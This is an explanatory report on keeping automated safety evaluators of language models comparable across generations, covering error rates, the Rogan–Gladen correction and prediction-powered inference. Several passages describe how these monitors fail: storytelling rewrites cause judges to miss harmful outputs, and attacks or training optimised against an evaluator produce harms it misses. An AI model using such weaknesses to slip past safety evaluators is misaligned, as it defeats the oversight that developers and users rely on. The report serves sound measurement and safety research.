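# Keeping automated AI safety evaluators comparable across model generations when human labels are scarce

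## What does it take for safety scores to be comparable across model generations?

An automated safety evaluator, often called a judge or grader, is an AI system that reads another AI model's outputs and judges whether they are harmful. It is usually a large language model with written grading instructions. The model being evaluated is called the target model. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) calls such evaluators the primary way to evaluate safety at scale, and *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) describes them as the default for open-ended outputs, meaning free text that no answer key can mark. When a developer releases a new model, much of the evidence that it is safer than the last one comes from an evaluator's scores.

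Safety scores depend on more than the target model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that policies, graders and datasets change over time, so readers should generally not compare its results directly with scores from earlier cards. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* quotes a related point from a November 2026 Anthropic post: "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it".

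### What an evaluator receives and returns

Anthropic's engineers describe an evaluation as an input to an AI system plus grading logic for the output. In a safety test, the evaluator supplies the grading logic. It typically receives the user's request (or the whole conversation), the target model's response, and a prompt describing what counts as harmful. The prompt can be very short. *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026), a paper on safety training, includes one that describes the evaluator as "a safety classifier for large language model outputs" and instructs it to judge, without explanation, whether the assistant's behaviour is harmful under standard safety guidelines.

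An evaluator may return a verdict (harmful or harmless), a grade, or a probability of harm. With a grade or a probability, someone has to choose a threshold above which an output counts as harmful, and that choice affects the measured rate of harm. *ADVERSA* (2026), a small study of how models withstand multi-turn attacks, had three evaluators grade responses from 1 to 5. Most grades were 1 or 2, and a 5 appeared only where all three evaluators agreed on it. The evaluators differed in how often they gave a 3, the grade for responses with relevant but not actionable information. Moving the threshold from just below 3 to just above it would therefore change the measured rate of harm for the same conversations, by an amount that depends on the evaluator.

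*How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) found that 79% of safety benchmarks reduce safety to a pass/fail rate, and criticises this rate for ignoring severity. The criticism is fair, but developers mostly report the pass/fail rate, and its errors are the easiest to analyse. The raw rate is the share of outputs that the evaluator calls harmful. Developers want to know the violation rate, which is the share that trusted human reviewers would call harmful. The reviewers' verdict on a single output is its reference label.

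Automated evaluators are needed because reference labels are scarce. In *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, a guide for researchers, Anthropic asks for clinical and subject-matter experts, particularly for cases at the border between pass and fail. It also suggests at least 1,000 distinct items for simple single-turn tests (100 for complex multi-turn ones) and several attempts at each. Comparing two models on 1,000 single-turn items, with five attempts per item, produces 10,000 outputs. If each took two minutes to read, experts would need over 330 hours, and the next model would produce new outputs to label. Harmful outputs are scarcer still, since a random sample of 200 outputs from a model with a 6% violation rate contains only about 12 of them.

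A comparison of two model generations is meant to show whether the violation rate fell, and by how much. The differences are often small. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single-turn harmful requests "somewhat more often" than recent Claude models. A small change in the evaluator could create or hide a difference of that size.

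### Four things that can change

The developer wants to measure changes in the **target model**, but one model name can refer to different versions because developers update models after launch. OpenAI notes that its comparison figures for earlier models may come from later versions than those it tested at launch.

**The evaluator** may change in its weights, prompt or threshold. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) isolated the effect of the weights by keeping the items and prompts fixed and replacing each evaluator with the next release from the same family. Qwen 3.6 scored the items about a third of a standard deviation more leniently than Qwen 3.5. Mistral-Small 3.2 used a single score for 93% of the items in the main pool. The items were machine-learning research proposals, so the sizes of these shifts are weak evidence about safety verdicts, but a new evaluator can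 score the same inputs differently under the same instructions whatever the subject. A newer evaluator is also not necessarily more accurate. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) compared successive releases of the MiniMax models on general judgment datasets and found no reliable gain in accuracy from one release to the next.

*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) found that pairs of evaluators agreed on 63% to 88% of identical items. Rewriting the policy in the prompt, without changing the evaluator's weights, flipped the pass/fail verdict on 2.9% to 7.4% of items. Different evaluators were sensitive to different rewordings, so a wording that gives stable verdicts with the old evaluator may not do so with the new one. Disagreement also varies by kind of harm. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that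 how much evaluators disagreed about the same input varied across six safety criteria.

**The mix of inputs.** The same model produces more harmful outputs on a test with more hard requests. The mix also includes topic, language, conversation length and format. *Safety Under Scaffolding* found that measured safety varied with whether the target model answered multiple-choice or open-ended questions. Choosing test prompts by looking at earlier models' failures can also skew comparisons. OpenAI built its main set of challenging prompts around cases in which its existing models did not yet respond well, and states that the error rates do not represent average traffic. For a separate test of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), it instructed attacker models to jailbreak earlier GPT models. It then found, as one would expect, that those earlier models refused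 less often than the new one. Both generations faced the same prompts, but the selection favoured the newer model. The result is good evidence about robustness to known attacks, but rather weak evidence about how much safer the new model is in general.

**The human standard.** A developer may revise its policy so that reviewers now label as harmful what they used to accept, but the evaluator's judgments may not change to match. Alloula and colleagues tested 13 evaluators, both general-purpose models and specialised safety classifiers, and found them broadly unlikely to update their judgments when a new definition of safety differed from their prior one. An unchanged evaluator can therefore become less accurate when the reference labels change.

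To attribute a difference in scores to the target model, a developer has to account for the other three. The human standard has to be the same for both models, because no statistical adjustment can convert a violation rate under one definition of harm into a rate under another. If the policy changes, reviewers have to relabel a sample of the old model's outputs under the new policy. For the mix of inputs, the developer can either run both models on the same prompts or, if both tests cover every category, reweight the results by category to a common mix.

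To keep scores comparable, a developer can either keep the evaluator fixed or change it and adjust for its errors. Keeping it fixed is simpler, and *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, calls for evaluations with locked versions. It also points out that organisations use different protocols, judges and reporting conventions, which makes scores hard to compare between developers even at a single point in time. A developer cannot always keep an evaluator fixed, however, because providers retire hosted models, and will not want to keep a weak one forever just for continuity. Developers can detect a change in the evaluator with an anchor set, a fixed collection of outputs with frozen reference labels. Adjusting for the change also requires a description of the evaluator's errors.

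### How an evaluator's errors enter the score

Two numbers describe the errors of an evaluator that returns verdicts. Both come from medical testing, and both treat "harmful" as the positive result:

- Sensitivity is the share of truly harmful outputs that the evaluator calls harmful.
- Specificity is the share of truly harmless outputs that the evaluator calls harmless.

"Truly" here means according to the reference labels. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) likewise treats human judgment as the ground truth and assumes that the reviewers have already settled their disagreements.

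Youden's J is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. A perfect evaluator has a J of 1. An evaluator that flags harmful and harmless outputs at the same rate has a J of 0, and its verdicts carry no information about harm.

The raw rate follows by counting. Write $\theta$ for the violation rate. A fraction $\theta$ of the outputs is harmful, and the evaluator flags a share of these equal to its sensitivity. The remaining fraction, $1-\theta$, is harmless, and the evaluator wrongly flags a share equal to one minus its specificity. Every flag comes from one of these two groups, so

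$$\text{raw rate} = \theta \times \text{sensitivity} + (1-\theta) \times (1-\text{specificity}).$$

Lee and colleagues give this equation with "correct" as the positive class; the algebra is the same. Collecting the terms in $\theta$ gives a more revealing form:

$$\text{raw rate} = (1-\text{specificity}) + J \times \theta.$$

The score is a straight-line function of real harm. It starts at the false-alarm rate, which is the score a perfectly safe model would receive, and has slope J, so each additional point of real harm adds J points.

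Suppose a developer tests Model A with its old evaluator and, a generation later, tests Model B with a new one.

| | Model A, old evaluator | Model B, new evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Violation rate | 10% | 6% |
| Sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Specificity | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Youden's J | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Harmful outputs flagged, per 1,000 outputs | 90 of 100 | 57 of 60 |
| Harmless outputs flagged, per 1,000 outputs | 45 of 900 | 113 of 940 |
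| Raw rate | 13.5% | 17.0% |

For Model A, the equation gives 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.135, or 13.5%. For Model B, it gives 0.06 × 0.95 + 0.94 × 0.12 = 0.1698, or 17.0%. The reported score rose by about a quarter even though harmful outputs fell by two fifths. A reader who saw only the reported scores would wrongly conclude that the new model is less safe.

Either evaluator, used on both models, would have put them in the right order (if its error rates are the same for both). The old evaluator would have given Model B 10.1%, down from 13.5%. The new one would have given Model A 20.3%, against 17.0% for Model B. With a single evaluator the starting point of the line is the same on both sides and drops out of the difference, which leaves J times the true change: 0.85 × 4 points, or 3.4 points, with the old evaluator. With two evaluators the starting points differ, here by 7 points, and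 the gap between them swamps a real improvement of 4. The two values of J are almost equal, so J alone gives no warning of the problem. (If the developer knows each evaluator's error rates, it can invert the equation and recover 10% and 6%; estimating those rates from a few labels is the harder part.)

### Why specificity matters most when harm is rare

The new evaluator in the example is better at catching harm, but this hardly affects the score. Its extra 0.05 of sensitivity applies only to the 6% of outputs that are harmful and adds 0.3 points to the raw rate. Its loss of 0.07 in specificity applies to the other 94% and adds 6.6 points. In general, a one-point rise in sensitivity raises the raw rate by $\theta$ points, and a one-point drop in specificity raises it by $1-\theta$ points. At a violation rate of 10%, a change in specificity therefore moves the raw rate nine times as much as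 an equal change in sensitivity. At 1%, it moves the rate 99 times as much. At that violation rate, even an evaluator that catches every harmful output and has a specificity of 0.99 will report a raw rate of about 2%, which is double the true rate, and half of its flags will be false.

This also determines the direction of the error. Lee and colleagues show that an imperfect evaluator's raw rate is too high when the true rate is below a threshold and too low when it is above. The threshold is $(1-\text{specificity})/(2-\text{sensitivity}-\text{specificity})$, which is 33% for the old evaluator in the example and 71% for the new one. Except on deliberately adversarial prompts, violation rates in safety tests will often be well below these thresholds, so uncorrected scores will tend to overstate harm. The overstatement grows in relative terms as models get safer, because false alarms remain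 while real violations become rarer.

Some known weaknesses of evaluators make them flag safe behavior as unsafe. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* added irrelevant details to the policy text, such as version numbers and notes from a review committee, and 2.5% to 10.5% of verdicts flipped, mostly from safe to unsafe. Where the original safe verdicts were right, these flips lower specificity, and the flip rates are as large as many of the violation rates a developer would hope to compare.

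Sensitivity still matters, because an evaluator with a sensitivity of 0.50 and a specificity of 0.95 has a J of 0.45 and would shrink the 4-point improvement between the two models to 1.8 points. The harms it misses may also be the worst ones. Business Standard, reporting on Anthropic's November paper, gives the example of an evaluator that rates a response as safe because it includes a warning, even though the response also contains harmful information.

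### Why high agreement with humans is not enough

Developers often validate an evaluator by reporting how often it agrees with human reviewers. Suppose the developer in the example had checked both evaluators on a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs. The old evaluator would have agreed with the reviewers on 92.5% of the set and the new one on 91.5%. Switching to the new evaluator reversed the ranking of the two models, even though most people would judge the switch safe from these agreement rates.

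Two evaluators can agree with human reviewers equally often and still report very different rates of harm, because agreement counts missed harms and false alarms together, while in the raw rate they offset each other. For example, if 6 of 100 outputs are harmful, two evaluators could each agree with the reviewers on 95. One whose five errors are all missed harms would flag one output and report 1%, while one whose five errors are all false alarms would flag eleven and report 11%. An evaluator that called everything harmless would agree on 94 of the 100, but its J would be 0.

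Correlations have the same defect. *Alignment-Weighted DPO* tested its evaluator's robustness by rewording the prompt and correlating the two sets of scores, and took the result as a sign of consistent behaviour. But a correlation stays the same if every score rises by the same amount, even though that rise can push many outputs over a threshold. In the policy-rewriting results, some items crossed the pass/fail line while rank correlations between the original and rewritten versions stayed between 0.86 and 0.94.

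A developer therefore needs to know each evaluator's sensitivity and specificity separately. It needs these figures for the outputs it is scoring, because the equation does not guarantee that error rates measured on Model A's outputs will hold for Model B's.

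## Do evaluators make different errors on newer models?

Evaluators often make different errors on newer models, even when the evaluator itself hasn't changed. The most direct evidence, which compares responses from older and newer models, shows moderate drops in accuracy, but it covers maths and general knowledge rather than harm. Studies of harm verdicts show larger changes, but they compare different target models, attacks and writing styles rather than successive generations. The direction of the change also depends on the evaluator, so a developer cannot assume either that a newer model's scores will be too low or that they will be too high.

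### Accuracy on older and newer responses

Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, simulated a change of model generation. They had nine openly available models answer each question 20 times and grouped the models by how often a single attempt was right. On DeepScaleR, a set of 40,000 olympiad-style maths problems, four older or smaller models (such as Gemma-2-9B) were right 17% to 26% of the time, compared with 42% to 50% for five newer or larger ones (such as Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.3-70B). The researchers repeated the experiment on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from 14 fields.

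Each test item was a question with one correct and one incorrect response from the same model, and the evaluator had to pick the correct one. It got credit only if it did so with the responses shown in both orders, so guessing at random each time would score 25%. The study used known answers to determine which response was correct, so it did not need human labels.

Singh and colleagues fine-tuned three language models as evaluators on about 70,000 pairs of either older or newer responses. The table gives results for one of their three training recipes, direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the evaluator to prefer correct verdicts to incorrect ones. Each cell shows accuracy on older responses, then on newer ones, for maths questions that were not in the training data.

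| Evaluator's training | Llama-3.1-8B | Ministral-8B | Mistral-24B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.8% → 27.8% | 33.8% → 29.1% | 40.8% → 38.0% |
| Older responses | 39.4% → 33.9% | 56.4% → 54.9% | 68.6% → 65.4% |
| Newer responses | 39.6% → 40.9% | 57.2% → 59.2% | 66.3% → 69.7% |
| Older, then newer | 40.1% → 37.2% | 55.3% → 54.8% | 66.8% → 66.1% |

Across the three recipes, all nine evaluators trained on older responses did worse on newer ones, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points (3.6 on average). On MMLU-Pro, the losses were 0.1 to 1.8 points. With about 2,500 pairs per test, chance could produce a difference of nearly 3 points, so the MMLU-Pro results are weak evidence even though they were all losses.

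The untrained evaluators lost 2.7 to 4.7 points on the maths questions, about as much as the ones trained on older responses, so outdated training data does not seem to be the main cause. Newer responses seem to have been harder to judge in themselves, perhaps because a stronger model's wrong answers are more plausible. The choice of questions may also have contributed. Singh and colleagues kept a question for a given model only if the model's attempts included both a right and a wrong answer, which will tend to remove easy questions for a stronger model. Using a general-purpose model with a grading prompt, which nobody has tuned on old outputs, therefore does not protect a developer from this problem.

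Training on newer responses did remove the gap. Eight of the nine evaluators trained this way were more accurate on newer responses than on older ones, and on newer responses they scored 0.3 to 7.6 points higher than their counterparts trained on older responses. They also remained usable on older responses, scoring between 3.3 points below and 2.1 points above those counterparts, which helps a developer who wants to rescore the previous generation with a retrained evaluator.

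Singh and colleagues also tried training an evaluator on older responses and then a little further on newer ones, instead of training it from scratch on newer ones. On unseen questions, the further-trained Ministral and Mistral evaluators were still about 4 points less accurate on newer responses than those trained from scratch, although the paper describes this difference as approaching zero. It also calls the result of further training a more balanced adaptation. The accuracy gap between older and newer responses did narrow, but for these two evaluators this was mostly because accuracy on older responses fell.

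New questions mattered at least as much as new models. Singh and colleagues found that evaluators were less accurate on responses to unseen maths questions than on fresh responses to questions from the training data in 17 of 18 cases, by 4.9 points on average and 10.2 at worst. Developers often refresh their test prompts when they release a model, which could change the evaluator's errors even if the new model wrote exactly like the old one. Validating an evaluator on prompts from its training data will also make it look better than it is.

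Picking the better of two maths answers is a different task from deciding whether one output is harmful, and accuracy on pairs cannot be split into sensitivity and specificity. The results therefore show that errors change with the target model, but not whether those changes would raise or lower the raw rate of outputs judged harmful. The newer models in the study were also stronger and often larger, so the results don't separate the effect of age from that of capability.

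### Harm verdicts across target models, attacks and types of harm

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) audits four specialised safety evaluators against human labels. The researchers took 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard safety test set, and put them to four target models, directly and through four kinds of attack. People graded the outputs from 1 to 5, and a grade of 3 (partial compliance) or higher counted as harmful. The researchers reviewed 90 of the outside labellers' assignments and agreed with 95% of their harmful-or-harmless verdicts.

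The ICML conference abstract of *A Coin Flip for Safety* gives 6,642 labels, which matches the paper's two batches of 2,370 and 4,272, so the figure of 6,442 elsewhere in the paper looks like a misprint. The paper also counts 1,437 harmful outputs and 5,205 harmless ones but swaps their percentages, giving 78% as harmful and 22% as harmless. The counts would make about 22% of the labelled outputs harmful, which fits the paper's remark that the number of outputs falls as the grade rises.

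To compare evaluators, the researchers drew a subset of 2,746 outputs with equal numbers of harmful and harmless ones for each combination of target model and attack. On a balanced set, Youden's J is twice the accuracy minus one, so an accuracy of 50% corresponds to a J of 0. Many of the evaluators were close to that. The audit separates three kinds of shift:

- Target model: on direct requests, the HarmBench evaluator was right about 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's outputs and 58% of those from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. These figures correspond to a J of −0.10 and 0.16.
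- Attack: accuracy differed considerably between attacks, but the pattern depended on the target model. Direct requests produced some of the hardest outputs to judge from Llama-3.1-8B and considerably easier ones from the Gemma model.
- Type of harm: accuracy varied between harm categories and between individual requests. On the 41 requests that evaluators judged most accurately, average accuracy was 70%, against 57% on the full set (a figure caption gives 53%).

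The second result, that an attack's effect depends on the target model, makes it hard to adjust for these shifts one at a time. A developer cannot measure the effect on the old model and assume it will be the same on the new one. Outputs from the smaller target models were also slightly harder to judge than those from the larger ones, the reverse of what Singh and colleagues found for maths.

A different threshold would not have helped much. For the JailJudge evaluator on Llama-3.1-8B's outputs, the AUROC ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack. The AUROC is the probability that an evaluator scores a randomly chosen harmful output higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance. Averaging several evaluators' scores did not help either, because they tended to fail on the same outputs.

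These errors changed how robust the target models appeared. Safety researchers commonly count an attack as successful on a request if the evaluator flags any of its outputs, so false alarms accumulate as the number of attempts grows. If an evaluator wrongly flags 1% of harmless outputs, and its errors are independent, 100 harmless outputs have a 63% chance of producing at least one flag. One attack in the audit made up to 10,000 attempts per request. In the paper's highlighted example, this attack had the highest reported success rate, but the lowest once the researchers multiplied each rate by the share of flags that human labels confirmed. This adjustment removes false alarms but does not add back missed harms. Attack results from two model generations are therefore hard to compare unless the number of attempts and the false-alarm rate are the same for both.

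The near-chance accuracy describes how the evaluators perform on suspicious outputs, not on a whole test, because the researchers sent an output to human labellers only if another evaluator, StrongREJECT, had already flagged it. This saved effort, but it removed the plain refusals that make up most of the outputs in a safety test and that evaluators usually get right. Suppose StrongREJECT flags 100 of 1,000 outputs, of which 22 are harmful, and the other 900 are all harmless. A second evaluator that passes those 900 and flags half of the other 100 at random would raise 39 false alarms among 978 harmless outputs. Its J would be 0 on the 100 outputs StrongREJECT flagged, but on the full 1,000 its specificity would be 96% and its J 0.46. It would still report a raw violation rate of 5% when the true rate is 2.2%, so the problem is real. The filter may also account for some of the differences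 between target models, since it could have selected harder cases from one than from another.

A smaller audit in *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) had less bleak results. Two raters labelled 240 outputs, chosen to include many on which automated evaluators disagreed, and resolved their own disagreements through discussion. They judged 132 outputs to be clearly safe or clearly harmful. GPT-4o matched the human label on 103 of these (about 78%) and Llama-Guard on 102 (about 77%). The other 108 outputs were ambiguous or partial. *A Coin Flip for Safety* counts partial compliance as harmful, so some of the evaluator errors it reports may be disagreements about that definition.

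### Changing only the style

Target models differ in both what they write and how they present it, which makes it hard to tell why an evaluator's errors change. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) varied the presentation while keeping the content as constant as they could. They took 100 labelled outputs, half of them harmful, and had a language model rewrite each one as a bulleted list, as formal news and as a story. People who couldn't see the original labels then labelled the rewritten outputs, and their labels matched the originals in 99% to 100% of cases. Any large change in an evaluator's errors therefore had to come from the presentation.

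Lists made little difference, and the news style affected mainly the HarmBench evaluator. Storytelling had the largest effect:

| Evaluator | Harmful outputs missed, of 50 (original → story) | Harmless outputs flagged, of 50 (original → story) |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 6 → 18 | 11 → 7 |
| ShieldGemma | 25 → 35 | 5 → 2 |
| WildGuard | 1 → 6 | 6 → 3 |
| LLaMA Guard 3 | 2 → 1 | 6 → 9 |

The HarmBench evaluator's false negative rate (one minus sensitivity) rose from 0.12 to 0.36. Three of the four evaluators became more lenient towards stories, while LLaMA Guard 3 became slightly stricter. With only 50 outputs in each group, the HarmBench evaluator's 12 extra misses are hard to attribute to chance, but the changes of three or four false alarms could easily be noise.

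Taken at face value, these error rates would have a large effect on a safety score. If the true violation rate were 6%, the HarmBench evaluator would flag 26% of the original outputs but 17% of the stories, making the model look much safer. LLaMA Guard 3 would flag 17% of the originals and 23% of the stories, making it look less safe. Most of each change comes from the uncertain false-alarm counts, so the sizes are only illustrative. Still, two evaluators could give opposite results on whether a new model is safer, even if only its style had changed. Correcting the new model's score with error rates measured on the old model's outputs would leave this bias in the comparison.

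### Which causes the evidence isolates

Unfamiliar style is the best-supported cause, because Eiras and colleagues changed the style and the human verdicts barely changed. Their experiment doesn't show how much style matters between real generations, because they asked for a storytelling voice, and a new model's style will usually differ from its predecessor's in less obvious ways. In *Reliable to Expressive*, Lim, Choi and Kim cite the 0.24 swing as part of their case for training evaluators on varied grading criteria.

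The evidence that newer models produce harder or subtler content is more mixed. The losses among Singh and colleagues' untrained evaluators suggest that this happens in maths, but the researchers did not hold style constant, so the newer responses could also have been less familiar. For harm, the variation between requests in *A Coin Flip for Safety* shows that some content is harder to judge, but not that newer models produce more of it. They plausibly could, because as models stop complying with blatant requests, a larger share of the remaining violations may depend on context. Alloula and colleagues found that evaluators tended not to update their judgements when the context or the definition of safety changed, which would make such violations easy to misjudge. None of these studies tested this whole explanation.

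Self-preference is an evaluator's tendency to favour outputs like its own. Singh and colleagues cite earlier work in which models recognised and favoured their own responses, so they excluded each evaluator's own responses from its data. Both responses in a pair also came from the same model, so a preference for one model's outputs could not determine the choice. The losses they found on newer responses therefore arose without self-preference, but their design does not measure how large its effect can be. Self-preference could matter in a safety test if a developer builds the evaluator from the same base model as the new target model. The evaluator might then miss more of the new model's harms than of the old model's, making the new model look safer than it is, though this is still a conjecture for harm verdicts.

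Training the target model against the evaluator could have a similar effect. Developers use automated evaluators to supply rewards during training as well as to score the finished model. If the same evaluator does both jobs, training will remove more of the harmful outputs it catches than of those it misses. Suppose the old model produces 100 harmful outputs per 1,000, of which the evaluator catches 90. Training then removes 80 of those 90 and none of the 10 that the evaluator misses. The new model produces 20 harmful outputs per 1,000, and the evaluator catches 10. The evaluator's sensitivity has fallen from 0.90 to 0.50, although its weights, prompt and threshold are the same. The new model is much safer, but an estimate that still used the old sensitivity would put its harmful outputs at about 11 per 1,000 rather than 20.

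None of these studies trained a target model in this way. The closest evidence comes from *A Coin Flip for Safety*, in which one attack used an evaluator's feedback to improve its prompts. JailJudge's AUROC on Llama-3.1-8B's outputs was 0.48 for that attack, against 0.64 for a similar attack without the feedback. We would expect this gap if optimising against an evaluator produced outputs that are hard for evaluators to judge. But this is a single comparison on one target model, and as the attacks progressed, human-rated harm stayed roughly flat and the evaluators' scores did not rise consistently. An attack also changes only the prompt, not the target model's weights, so the result is weak evidence of how large the effect would be after training.

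## How can a few human labels correct an evaluator's score?

A developer with evaluator verdicts on thousands of outputs and human labels on a few hundred can combine the two to estimate the violation rate. The outputs with both a human label and a verdict form the calibration set. One approach uses this set to estimate the evaluator's sensitivity and specificity, then uses those estimates to correct the raw rate, which is the share of outputs the evaluator marks as violations. Another approach calculates the average difference between the human labels and the evaluator's verdicts in the calibration set and adjusts the raw rate by that amount.

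Both approaches need a calibration set that represents the outputs in the test. We assume for now that the labelled and unlabelled outputs come from the same target model and the same mix of inputs, since a correction can fail when the target model changes. The developer also has to keep the calibration set separate from any labelled examples used to choose the evaluator or tune its prompt.

### Reversing the evaluator's errors

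Solving the earlier equation for the violation rate, by subtracting the false-alarm rate (one minus specificity) from the raw rate and dividing by J, gives

$$\text{violation rate} = \frac{\text{raw rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{J}.$$

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978, as a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It recovers the true rates in the earlier example:

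- Model A: (0.135 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.85 = 0.085 / 0.85 = 10%
- Model B: (0.1698 + 0.88 − 1) / 0.83 = 0.0498 / 0.83 = 6%

The models are now in the right order, even though different evaluators scored them. The corrected rates are exact because the example supplies exact error rates, but a developer has to estimate those from the calibration set. If the developer had estimated the new evaluator's specificity as 0.82 instead of 0.88, Model B's corrected rate would have been −1.3%. An error that large is quite possible with 100 harmless labels. Developers report a negative estimate as zero, but it is a sign that the calibration set is too small.

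### How precise is the corrected rate?

Lee and colleagues give a formula for the variance of the Rogan–Gladen estimate. Converting it from their positive class, "correct", to "harmful" swaps sensitivity with specificity and turns the estimated rate into one minus itself, but the formula keeps its form. Write $p$ for the raw rate, $\theta$ for the violation rate, $n$ for the number of outputs that only the evaluator has judged, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ for the numbers of harmful and harmless outputs in the calibration set. Then

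$$\text{variance} = \frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \theta^2\,\frac{\text{sens}\,(1-\text{sens})}{m_1} + (1-\theta)^2\,\frac{\text{spec}\,(1-\text{spec})}{m_0}\right].$$

Each term covers one quantity the developer has to estimate. A one-point error in the raw rate moves the corrected rate by 1/J points. A one-point error in sensitivity moves it by θ/J points, and one in specificity moves it by (1 − θ)/J points. The formula multiplies the sampling variance of each quantity by the square of its multiplier and adds the results.

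Suppose the developer has verdicts on 5,000 of Model A's outputs, plus a calibration set with 100 harmful and 100 harmless ones.

| Quantity | Its own standard error | Resulting error in the corrected rate |
|---|---|---|
| Raw rate | 0.48 points | 0.57 points |
| Sensitivity | 3.00 points | 0.35 points |
| Specificity | 2.18 points | 2.31 points |
| All three combined | | 2.40 points |

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so the estimate is 10% ± 4.7 points. That is too wide to establish a four-point improvement, even before counting Model B's uncertainty. With the same numbers of outputs and labels, Model B's estimate is 6% ± 7.3 points, and the difference between the models is 4 ± 8.7 points. More verdicts would barely help, because almost all the uncertainty comes from estimating specificity on 100 outputs labeled harmless. Even unlimited verdicts would narrow Model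 A's interval only to ± 4.6 points.

For small samples, Lee and colleagues recommend an adjusted interval. It adds one imaginary success and one failure to the counts used to estimate sensitivity and specificity, makes a similar adjustment to the raw rate, and shifts the interval's centre slightly. Without the adjustment, an evaluator that made no mistakes on 30 labelled outputs would appear to have error rates known exactly. For Model A, the adjusted interval runs from about 3.7% to 14.0%.

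Lee and colleagues tested this adjusted interval in a simulation where the evaluator had a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. With "harmful" as the positive class, such an evaluator catches 90% of harmful outputs and passes 70% of harmless ones. Each simulated test had 1,000 unlabelled outputs and 200 labelled ones, half of them harmful, and they ran 10,000 tests at each of 21 true rates. Intervals around the raw rate almost never contained the true rate, except at a few values where the evaluator's two kinds of error roughly cancelled out. The corrected intervals contained it close to 95% of the time at every value. This confirms that the method works when its assumptions hold, which the simulation guaranteed.

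They also tried it on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare responses from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. With GPT-4.1-mini as the evaluator, the researchers estimated how often human voters preferred each of six models. In each of 100 random splits, they used 10% of the votes for calibration and hid the rest. The 95% intervals were reliable, containing the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time, depending on the model. But they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, so they could only have detected large differences.

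### When the evaluator is worth using at all

A developer with 200 labels on randomly chosen outputs could ignore the evaluator and report the share that humans called harmful. For Model A, this would give 10% ± 4.2 points, which is narrower than the ± 4.7 points above. This comparison slightly understates the evaluator's value, because the ± 4.7 points assumed equal numbers of harmful and harmless labels. With 200 random labels, about 20 of them harmful, the Rogan–Gladen interval is ± 3.9 points. Adding 5,000 verdicts from a fairly good evaluator therefore reduces the margin of error by only 0.3 points.

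Lee and colleagues worked out when the Rogan–Gladen correction gives a more precise estimate than human labels alone. If sensitivity and specificity are equal and verdicts are unlimited, both must be at least 93% at a violation rate of 10%, 95% at a rate of 6%, and 99% at a rate of 1%. The requirement rises as violations become rarer because false alarms then make up a larger share of the flagged responses. None of the seven evaluators they tested on Chatbot Arena met the condition, although the strongest came close. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, another set of human preferences between responses. For a target model that is already fairly safe, the correction will therefore often be less precise than the human labels it depends on.

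A weak evaluator makes the problem much worse, since the standard error grows in proportion to 1/J. At a J of 0.2, the correction multiplies every sampling error by five. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, cites a finding from epidemiology that the corrected estimate can have a larger typical error than the raw one. This could happen with Model A, whose corrected rate would have a standard error of 3.8 points with only 50 random labels, compared with a bias of 3.5 points in the raw rate. Fiedler also found an evaluator with a J of 0.09 on one model's answers to biology questions, with a 95% interval from −0.06 to 0.25. Since that interval includes zero, the correction could be dividing by a number close to zero or by one with the wrong sign.

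### Correcting by the average difference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, does not divide by J. It counts harmful as 1 and harmless as 0, and adds the average human-minus-evaluator difference on the calibration set to the evaluator's mean on the unlabelled outputs:

$$\text{PPI estimate} = \text{raw rate} + \text{average of (human label} - \text{evaluator verdict)}.$$

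A missed harm adds 1 to the sum of differences, a false alarm subtracts 1, and a correct verdict changes nothing.

Suppose the developer labels 200 random outputs from Model A. About 20 should be harmful, but by chance there are 24. The evaluator flags 22 of these and 8 of the 176 harmless ones, or 15% of the sample. The human labels alone would give a violation rate of 12%, which is too high. But the evaluator flags only 13.5% of the 5,000 unlabelled outputs, which suggests that the labelled sample contains more harm than usual. PPI adjusts for this and gives 13.5% + (12% − 15%) = 10.5%.

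PPI treats every extra flag in the sample as an extra harmful output, though a third of the flags on Model A's outputs are false alarms. PPI++, a refinement, gives the evaluator's information a weight, λ:

$$\text{PPI++ estimate} = \text{human rate} + \lambda \times (\text{raw rate} - \text{raw rate on the calibration set}).$$

A weight of 0 leaves the human labels alone, and a weight of 1 gives PPI. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, derive the weight that minimises the variance. For yes/no verdicts, it is the difference that a flag makes to the probability of harm, multiplied by the unlabelled share of all the outputs:

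$$\lambda = \frac{n}{n+m}\,\big[\Pr(\text{harmful} \mid \text{flagged}) - \Pr(\text{harmful} \mid \text{not flagged})\big],$$

where $m$ is the size of the calibration set. In the sample, 22 of the 30 flagged outputs were harmful (73%), as were 2 of the 170 others (1%). The weight is therefore 0.69, and the estimate is 12% − 0.69 × 1.5 points, or 11.0%. PPI happened to land closer to the truth in this draw, but over many draws PPI++ makes smaller errors.

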